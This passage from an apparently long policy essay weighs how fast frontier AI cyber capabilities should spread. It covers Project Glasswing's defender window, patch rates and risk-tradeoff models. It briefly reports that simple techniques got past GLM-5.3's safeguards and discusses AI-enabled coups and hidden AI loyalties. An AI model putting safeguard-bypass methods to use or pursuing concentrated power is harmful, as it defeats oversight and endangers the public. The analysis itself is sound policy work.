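| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

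Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker gains more because he has fewer steps to complete. The defender would finish about a month before the attacker with GPT-4o, but three weeks after him with Mythos Preview. A head start puts the defender ahead again, but only by a week or two, and users still have to install the patch, which helps explain why the benefit is moderate. In the game, the frequency of attacks is 0.34 if everyone gets Mythos Preview at once. If defenders get it first and the developer chooses the best *W*, the frequency falls to 0.27, about the same as when both sides had GPT-4o.

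The developer chooses *W* to maximise

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* × *W*

where *u* is the defender's welfare and *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer. The unit is the damage from one week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues set *c* at 0.05 after trying a range of values. The best window is then 24 weeks, or 168 days, which improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and costs the developer 1.2.

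The 168-day figure is only weakly supported. It comes from a game in which maintainers face two software flaws, and with one flaw the typical best window is 84 days. Nobody knows how either figure would change with the thousands of flaws that real maintainers face. The answer also depends on *c*, and the developer's real costs are private. The claim that some head start beats immediate release is better supported. For each of four successive upgrades, Landolt and colleagues redrew the probabilities 150 times within the range on which their simulated experts disagreed, and early access for defenders beat immediate release in 80% to 95% of the draws. But one language model played all five experts, so they may share mistakes, and the range may be too narrow.

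The most important assumption is that the attacker can't get an equivalent model from another source. In the game, he keeps the old model until the developer releases the new one, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for later work. In reality, the defenders' advantage ends when the developer releases its model or when attackers get an equivalent elsewhere, whichever comes first.

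### A window of 143 days

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by launching Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to offer such a model to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the launch |
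|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is close behind | 23 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights | 129 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 |

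Z.ai put GLM-5.3's weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, KIberblick, a German site that covers AI, reported the next day. Since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, that date is the best candidate for the end of the window. Defenders therefore had 143 days, 25 fewer than the 168 Landolt and colleagues recommend for two flaws and 59 more than the 84 they recommend for one.

The window may have closed much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. If GPT-5.5 gave attackers an equivalent, defenders had 23 days, and at the game's speeds the average defender would only just have found the flaw. But UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack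 in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so attackers still faced its safeguards and logs.

Open-weight models offered no such equivalent before August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. So the assumption held for almost five months for an attacker who wanted a private copy, but probably held only in part for one willing to trick a hosted model. The five-month figure also leaves out anyone who stole the weights of a closed model.

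In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, but one of them published such a model 87 days later. If other developers also expect more time than they get, a window planned around the leader's forecast will be too short for anyone who starts late.

How long defenders had also depends on how quickly users install each patch. If that takes nine weeks, as Landolt and colleagues assume, a vendor had to ship a patch by 26 June for it to reach everyone before GLM-5.3 did. The US order in June also interrupted selected users' access to Mythos 5.

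Z.ai's two-week hold lengthened the window by a tenth. On the same assumption, a patch shipped on the first day of the hold would have reached 22% of users by the last. The hold was more useful as a warning, because it told defenders roughly when a strong public model would arrive. Z.ai also invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code, and Axios reported its claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The hold may matter more as a precedent than for the time it added, since a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the press that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed a release of weights on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

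### What defenders fixed

Defenders found far more flaws than they fixed, at least in the cases outsiders can check. The Glasswing partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws within about six weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of these in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6.

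Progress was slower in open-source software, which is often the work of volunteers. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's public dashboard has newer totals for flaws of every severity.

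| Date in 2026 | Open-source flaws reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, from Coopersmith | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November, from Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even with no new reports. The rate probably understates what maintainers did, because some fix flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Some reports will also turn out to need no fix.

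*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the count nearest to the end of the window. Around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 open-source fixes out of 26,153 suspected flaws. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. In 18 cases somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

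VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was even harsher, counting 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. However, most of those findings were candidates that no human had yet reviewed, and the 217 came from a ledger that covers only some of the findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's and concluded that only part of the criticism holds. The fairer figure is the fix rate among flaws reported to maintainers, which is still low at 12%.

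Nobody outside the partner organisations knows how much they fixed in their own products. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, but it didn't publish the number of fixes. If partners fixed even a tenth of the 129,000, that would be about 30 times the open-source total at the end of the window. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in May, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have patched would help attackers. That is true of details about the flaws, but a count of fixes wouldn't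 help attackers.

Attackers have so far targeted only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That could mean the fixes came in time, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

The number of people available to fix flaws seems to have limited defenders more than access to the best model did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. These customers were fixing their own code with paid staff, so they didn't have to persuade volunteers to make the fixes. Landolt and colleagues' game gives a compatible result, as the defender's speed at writing and testing patches affects the number of attacks more than any other ability. A longer delay without more maintainers would mainly produce a longer list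 of unfixed flaws. Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos 5-level model at home. Even so, a temporary delay harms the public less than a permanent ban, and fixing 421 flaws is better than fixing none.

### Who chooses the defenders

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners. For the expansion in June, it consulted existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It picked organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

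These criteria make sense if the aim is to protect the most people with the fewest copies of a dangerous tool, but they favour large organisations. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, and by June it had admitted about 200. A small hospital benefits when its software supplier is a partner, but it can't use the tool to search its own network for mistakes that didn't come from a supplier. The developer may also give the best model to one security company and not to its competitor, and neither can appeal the decision.

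In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three levels of access, one each for defensive work, authorised attack testing and specialised research. In one test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for people with defensive access. They blocked none for authorised attack testers, and the model completed 34 of the tasks. Anthropic therefore decides which organisations may use the model and how much of its ability each one gets.

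Software vulnerability disclosure divides control between the researcher and the vendor. The researcher finds the flaw and starts the countdown to disclosure, the vendor has to meet that deadline, and neither can choose which users receive the patch. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic finds many of the flaws, selects the defenders and decides when the exclusive period ends.

### When one window follows another

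A single window gives whoever chooses the defenders a temporary advantage, but a series of windows could make that advantage permanent. Suppose a developer builds a new model every *G* weeks and reserves each one for selected defenders for *W* weeks. If *W* is at least as long as *G*, the selected group always has a better model than the public. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 by 9 June and Mythos 5.1 by early October, so *G* was roughly nine weeks and then no more than 17. With the 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues recommend, each exclusive period would start before the previous one ended.

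Anthropic has not yet given the public access to the full cyber abilities of any Mythos model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, but only organisations it has vetted can use Mythos. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its strongest hacking abilities. The public got an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos Preview because a competitor released one. Without competitors, a developer could restrict access for years and still call the delay temporary.

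How much early access entrenches the leader depends on the alternative. It concentrates power in the developer and its partners more than full release would, but less than if the developer kept the model to itself, as Davidson and colleagues fear. Early access gives the capability to 200 organisations that could notice misuse and defend against it. The narrow design of Fable 5 also helped, because it withheld one dangerous skill from the public instead of the whole model.

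The developer's own staff have the full model throughout the delay, whether or not outsiders get early access. Landolt and colleagues treat each week of delay as a loss to the developer, *c*, so they worry that it will choose a shorter delay than society needs. That is plausible for a company that depends on sales. But a developer that can use a withheld model to build the next one may gain from waiting, in which case *c* is zero or negative and the company would prefer too long a delay. This becomes more likely as AI research becomes more automated.

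A government could reduce the power of whoever chooses which defenders get access, without forcing anyone to publish a dangerous model. It could have an independent body set the criteria and hear appeals, and require the developer to open the programme to every qualified defender after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. The public version would keep its safeguards. This would help small defenders and competing security firms, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach a year is 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. The developer could shut a stolen account, though, which it can't do with stolen weights.

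## Is there a diffusion speed that minimises total risk?

Landolt and colleagues could calculate a best delay for a new model because they weighed only the protection that defenders gain against what the developer loses by waiting. Finding a best speed for diffusion in general would also require counting the chance that the leader uses the delay to take power. A moderate lag would not necessarily be safest. A very short lag increases the risk of misuse and a very long one increases the risk of domination, but the total of two risks that move in opposite directions need not be lowest in the middle.

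### When the middle is safest and when it is most dangerous

Suppose that a lag of zero carries no risk from concentrated power, and that this risk climbs towards a ceiling, *c*, as the lag grows. The risk of misuse is *m* when everybody gets a capability at once, and it falls towards zero as defenders use the time to prepare. With a lag of *L* months, total risk is

*R*(*L*) = *c*(1 − e^(−*L*/*a*)) + *m* × e^(−*L*/*b*)

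*a* measures how long a leader needs to consolidate power, and *b* measures how long defenders need to adapt. After *a* months, the risk from concentrated power has reached about 63% of its ceiling, and after *b* months, about 37% of the misuse risk remains. The numbers below are invented, with *c* and *m* both set at 10%.

| Leader's time (*a*) | Defenders' time (*b*) | Total risk with no lag | Total risk in between | Total risk with an endless lag |
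|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 10% | Lowest at 8.3 months, 7.5% | 10% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10% | 10% at every lag | 10% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 10% | Highest at 4.2 months, 12.5% | 10% |

In every row, a longer lag raises one risk and lowers the other, but a moderate lag is the best choice in the first row, makes no difference in the second and is the worst choice in the third.

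One more month of lag adds roughly (*c*/*a*) × e^(−*L*/*a*) to the risk from concentrated power and removes roughly (*m*/*b*) × e^(−*L*/*b*) from the risk of misuse. Total risk stops falling or rising where these amounts are equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives the turning point:

*L*\* = ln(*ma*/*cb*) / (1/*b* − 1/*a*)

In the first row this is ln(2) divided by (1/6 − 1/12), or 8.3 months. If *a* is longer than *b*, most of the misuse risk disappears before the leader has done much with its advantage, so the turning point is a minimum. If *a* is shorter, the leader gets most of the way to domination while defenders are still preparing, and an intermediate speed exposes the world to much of both dangers. The better choice is then immediate diffusion if *c* is larger than *m*, and secrecy if *m* is larger.

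Even when *a* is longer than *b*, the best lag may be zero. In the next table, *a* stays at 12 months, *b* at 6 months and *m* at 10%, and only the ceiling on the risk from concentrated power changes.

| Ceiling on the risk from concentrated power (*c*) | Safest lag | Total risk at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.6 months | 4.4% |
| 10% | 8.3 months | 7.5% |
| 15% | 3.5 months | 9.4% |
| 20% | None | 10% |

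People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which row is right, because they may weigh the harms differently. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny is twice as bad as a pandemic should double *c*, which moves the safest lag from 8.3 months to zero.

Getting the lag exactly right matters much less than knowing whether *a* or *b* is longer. In the first row of the first table, total risk is about 8% or less for any lag between 4 and 16 months. But if a government aims for 8.3 months when the leader needs only three to consolidate power, total risk is 11.9%, higher than at either extreme.

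Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. The best clue to *b* comes from open-source software. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the average report was then three months old, *b* would be about two years at that pace, although firms that pay staff to patch their own code seem far quicker. With *b* at two years, a moderate lag would be safest only if the leader needed more than two years to consolidate power, which is far longer than Davidson and colleagues fear.

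Changing *a* or *b* can also reduce risk more than choosing the best lag. If *a* is again 12 months and *b* is 6, the lowest possible risk is 7.5%. If better defences halve *b*, it falls to 5.3%. Doubling *a*, perhaps through audits for hidden loyalties and limits on how many autonomous weapons one person may command, has the same effect.

### Adding the risk of failed agreement

The formula leaves out the third risk in the trade-off argument, that rivals fail to agree on safety. Suppose this risk is 10% with no lag and falls at the same pace as the misuse risk, with *b* at 6 months. It then acts as extra misuse risk, so in the 12-month case the safest lag doubles to 16.6 months, where total risk is 8.75%. But if a wider gap between rivals makes agreement harder, this risk rises with the lag, as the risk from concentrated power does. If it rises to 10% at the same pace as that risk, the safest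 lag is zero instead of 16.6 months.

Economists have recently found support for both a positive and a negative effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A faster company is more likely to win a commercial prize for leadership, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

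| Case | Length of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing companies are inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the model to them. The other rows follow from the fit. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative danger by at least

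*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With three companies this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. More companies raise the bar, which supports the claim that diffusion makes restraint harder.

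However, Gan also considers what happens if every company publishes its findings immediately. Then no company can get ahead, so there is no prize for speed, and all of them work on a single shared frontier, so each takes into account all the danger its research adds. The bar falls to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, and the companies cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to about 0.06%. In this model, having several rivals with a short lag may be worse than having several with no lag, because any delay in publishing restores part of the prize for getting ahead.

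The result depends on perfect openness, but real companies would keep some research private. Gan also omits foreign rivals. The model leaves out misuse, which immediate publication would increase the most, and it counts leadership as a reward for the winner without including any harm to everyone else. The starting figure of 75% is very high, though refitting the model to 25% still leaves racing far more dangerous than a common rule, which lowers the risk to 3.8%.

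When rivals learn about a new capability can matter separately from when they acquire it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low, can hold each other to a safe pace if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A law requiring companies to report what their unreleased models can do would let rivals learn of new capabilities sooner without giving attackers a model to use.

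### Four ways to release a model

Commey comes closest to a full comparison, although he compares policies for a model that already exists rather than speeds of diffusion. His four policies are controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model; a defender-first window, which ends when the developer publishes the weights; safeguarded open weights, with default protections that a skilled user can remove; and minimally restricted open weights, with few such protections.

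Each policy's welfare score is the benefit from access minus the harm from attacks and the lasting harm from releasing a model that can't be recalled. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43.

In a simplified version of the model, he derives the point at which release becomes better than control. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate *λ* per year and the discount rate is *ρ*, then even under control they have the capability for a discounted share of the time equal to

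*F* = *λ* / (*λ* + *ρ*)

Release gives adversaries permanent access, but it also helps defenders and other users. Suppose that these benefits, minus the extra misuse by opportunists and the harm from being unable to recall the weights, offset 40% of the harm that adversaries would do with permanent access. Release is then better if *F*, the discounted share of time that adversaries would have access under control, is above 60%. With a discount rate of 35%, this happens when *λ*, the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, is above 0.53, which means they take less than 1.9 years on average. If the net benefits offset only 10% of the harm, adversaries would have to find a substitute within about four months on average. If opportunists do more damage than the benefits are worth, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

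The full model has no such simple threshold, so Commey calculates each policy's score at the baseline and then at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges he chose. He repeats this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Score at baseline | How often it is best, main ranges | How often it is best, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
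| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The window is narrowly best at the baseline, but safeguarded open weights are best more often overall. Controlled access is best at only 7.7% of points in the narrow ranges and 32.3% in the wide ones. The shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Someone could defend either conclusion by choosing the ranges.

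Whether controlled access is best depends most on misuse by opportunists, people who would attack only if a model were free and easy to get. Controlled access is best at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the range for their misuse and at 38.2% in the highest quarter. The number of opportunists is therefore one of the most useful things to measure, but nobody has measured it.

At the baseline the best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allows, so he warns against reading it as a recommendation. If selected defenders put the model to use at a rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance that they do so before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

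*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline *μ* of 2.5 and *λ* of 0.95, a 143-day window, the length of Project Glasswing's, succeeds 54% of the time. A window of 1.72 years succeeds 72% of the time, and a longer one can hardly do better, because adversaries often finish before defenders do. In his warning example, a slow defender faces a fast adversary, and a full year gives only an 11% chance of a head start.

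His baseline assumption that the default protections prevent 62% of misuse by opportunists favours the second policy. But when Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, simple techniques usually got past them. An opportunist may not bother to look up such a technique, so the protections may still stop some people. However, a figure lower than 62% would push safeguarded open weights towards the bottom of the baseline ranking.

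### What the ranking leaves out about power

Commey's comparison includes the danger of concentrated power only as a cost of keeping a model under control. That cost covers political capture, sudden withdrawal of a service and a single failure that affects everybody, among other things, and he sets it to zero at the baseline. The ranking above therefore applies to a world where a developer can keep a dangerous model to itself forever with no risk that it or its government will abuse the advantage.

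A small cost of control would change the result. Commey assumes that a window of *τ* years incurs a share 1 − e^(−*ρτ*) of the full cost, which is 45% for the 1.72-year window. This share has the same shape as the power term in the illustrative formula, with *a* at 34 months. The window beats safeguarded open weights by only 0.045, so a full cost of 0.10 would erase its lead, though a shorter window might still do better. For comparison, he assigns safeguarded open weights a cost of 0.38 because nobody can recall them. When he varies the cost of control between zero and 0.65, controlled access is best at 25.8% of points in the lowest quarter of that range and 12.7% in the highest.

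This is still a crude way to represent a coup. The discount rate sets how fast the cost grows, so the growth doesn't depend on whether the leader is using the withheld model to automate its own research, or on how far behind the nearest rival is. Commey acknowledges that the benefits and losses he assigns to each policy affect the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

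### Other attempts to weigh the risks together

No published model appears to make the risks of misuse and concentrated power both depend on the diffusion lag and then use measured inputs to find the safest lag. Commey's comes closest. Most of the others treat a lead as something the racers want and leave out its effects on everyone else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms raises both speed and the risk of doom, and that consolidating the industry can help. Its measure of danger doesn't include the power of the consolidated firm.

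*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a decisive advantage as the prize for winning the race. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors rush to deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for it. Greater catastrophic risk enlarges this region, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model greater risk encourages restraint. The results probably differ because a follower in the first model faces certain doom and so has little to lose by racing, while a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep earning profits while behind. Whether a long lag would cause a desperate race therefore depends on how badly the laggards expect the leader to treat them.

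A calculation can also strongly favour one policy while leaving out both dangers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) measures welfare as the profits of developers and of the firm that deploys their models, plus the gains to consumers. In one of its examples, a law requiring full openness raises welfare from 60.5 to 193.5, but neither figure includes harm from a cyberattack or a coup.

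The only other model that includes both the danger of too few people holding power and the danger of too many comes from moral philosophy. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people should have a say over the long-term future. A group that is too small may include nobody strongly committed to the right values, while one that is too large may include someone who would destroy everything. Suppose one person in 10,000 is committed in this way and one in a million is a destroyer. A group of 10,000 then has a 63% chance of including at least one committed person and a 1% chance of including a destroyer. For a group of a million, the chances are almost 100% and 63%.

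Based on its guesses, the essay estimates that the best number of people with power in this part of the model is about 10,000. It says that these guesses are very uncertain, that a single person probably couldn't destroy as much as they assume, and that the true best number is probably higher. The model also assumes that powerful people are no more alike than strangers, although a group that seized power together would probably share a background and an ideology. A longer diffusion lag would presumably leave fewer people with power, but nobody has worked out how many fewer, so the estimate can't be converted into a lag in months.

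*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence. A merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies and might make it harder to steal model weights, but China might respond by speeding up or trying harder to steal them. It would also remove competitors who might notice that an AI had a secret loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson, who have also warned about AI-enabled coups, think a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say that they are very uncertain and that "we haven't modeled it out". They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others do. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of their argument and still conclude that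 a merger would do more good than harm.

Expert surveys can't yet supply the numbers for the formula either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate many AI risks, including the centralisation of power, by how severe each would be and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. They gave ratings both for a future where governments and companies carry on as now and for one where they take practical precautions. But the experts rated the risks one at a time, so their answers don't show how each risk would change if a capability spread six months sooner.

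### Different capabilities, different answers

Even with better data, there might be no single best speed, because the best speed depends on the capability. The figures in this table are again invented, but they reflect differences that the evidence supports. A model that coaches novices in biology gives its owner little political power, and defences against a pathogen take a long time to build. A model that automates AI research gives its owner a great deal of power very quickly.

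| Capability | Power risk (*c*) | Leader's time (*a*) | Misuse risk (*m*) | Defenders' time (*b*) | Safest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 10% | 12 months | 10% | 6 months | 8.3 months |
| Helping a novice make a pathogen | 1% | 12 months | 10% | 18 months | As long as possible |
| Automating AI research | 20% | 3 months | 5% | 6 months | None |

Barnett and Scher would strongly object to the last row, because they think that spreading the ability to do AI research makes a halt harder to arrange. If immediate diffusion added a 20% risk of failed agreement, and that risk faded with a longer lag at the defenders' pace, the safest lag in that row would change from zero to as long as possible.

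One model may have all three abilities. Publishing its weights releases all three together, whereas a developer that hosts the model can have it refuse biological questions while helping with software.

Using a single lag also ignores the difference between recipients. The power risk depends mostly on the nearest rival's lag, and the misuse risk on lone attackers' lag. With *a* at 12 months and *b* at 6, suppose that rivals get an equivalent model after two months and lone attackers after 24. Total risk is then 1.7%, compared with 7.5% at the best single lag. The trade-off nearly disappears in this example, but only if no rival publishes its model, has it stolen, or is a hostile state that would misuse it.

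### A moving target

Faster AI progress makes each month of lead worth more, so a leader needs less time. If *a* is 12 months today and AI progress doubles in speed twice, *a* falls to six months and then three. Defenders may not speed up as much, since people still have to install patches, build vaccine factories and pass budgets. If *b* stays at six months, the world moves down the three rows of the first table, and a lag of 8.3 months goes from being the safest choice to being worse than either extreme.

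A rule that sets the lag in months would therefore go out of date just when it mattered most. One safeguard that Hadshar and Davidson suggest avoids this problem. A government could require the leading project to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, where "effective" means adjusted for improvements in training methods. Rivals would be at most about twelve months behind if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, and six months behind if it grows a hundredfold, so the lag shortens as progress speeds up. However, the rule would need inspectors who could measure computing power and methods inside the company, and each buyer would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

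### Losses that nobody can undo

Adding up probabilities also ignores the value of being able to change course. Because nobody can recall published weights, it seems sensible to wait for better information. Suppose releasing a model has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing a benefit of 10 units, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100 units. The expected value of releasing it now is −12. If a few months of testing would reveal which case is true, the developer could wait and release the model only if it was harmless, which would raise the expected value to 8.

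That calculation assumes that nothing irreversible happens during the wait. If the leader might use those months to entrench itself permanently, with the same loss of 100, waiting is better than immediate release only if the chance of this is below about 19%. The chance is probably well below that for a few months' delay with a model that finds software flaws, but it might not be for a model that could design its own successors. When releasing too early and waiting too long could both do permanent harm, it is unclear which choice is more cautious. A government that wants to keep its options open would have to limit what the leader may do with the model during the delay, as well as who else may have it.

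### Who sets the lag

Even if everyone agreed on the best lag, no one could simply impose it. Suppose a rival could get a capability by stealing it, copying it through distillation or developing it independently, and each route would take two years on average. If the three routes are independent, their rates add, as Commey shows, and the average wait is only eight months. Blocking one route completely extends the wait to twelve months. The wait is also unpredictable. If a lag averages 8.3 months but varies as randomly as Commey assumes, total risk in the 12-month case is 8.3% instead of 7.5%.

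Governments control different parts of the process. American restrictions on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't prevent a Chinese company from releasing a model it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services apply to companies that serve users in China, and they can't recall copies that people abroad have downloaded. The United States also promotes American open-weight models, which helps American defenders and gives everyone else access sooner.

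In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days after announcing it. Open-weight models are now only months behind the leading models at hacking, so a similar delay by one company probably would not keep that ability scarce. The leading companies could keep it scarce for longer by acting together, but only until a rival caught up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that this would take about a year if the leaders stopped completely. A longer pause would need the rival's agreement.

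Shortening the lag can also be difficult. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A well-funded competitor could start using it that week, while a small clinic that wanted to keep patient data on its own machines would have to wait for a model that needed far less hardware.
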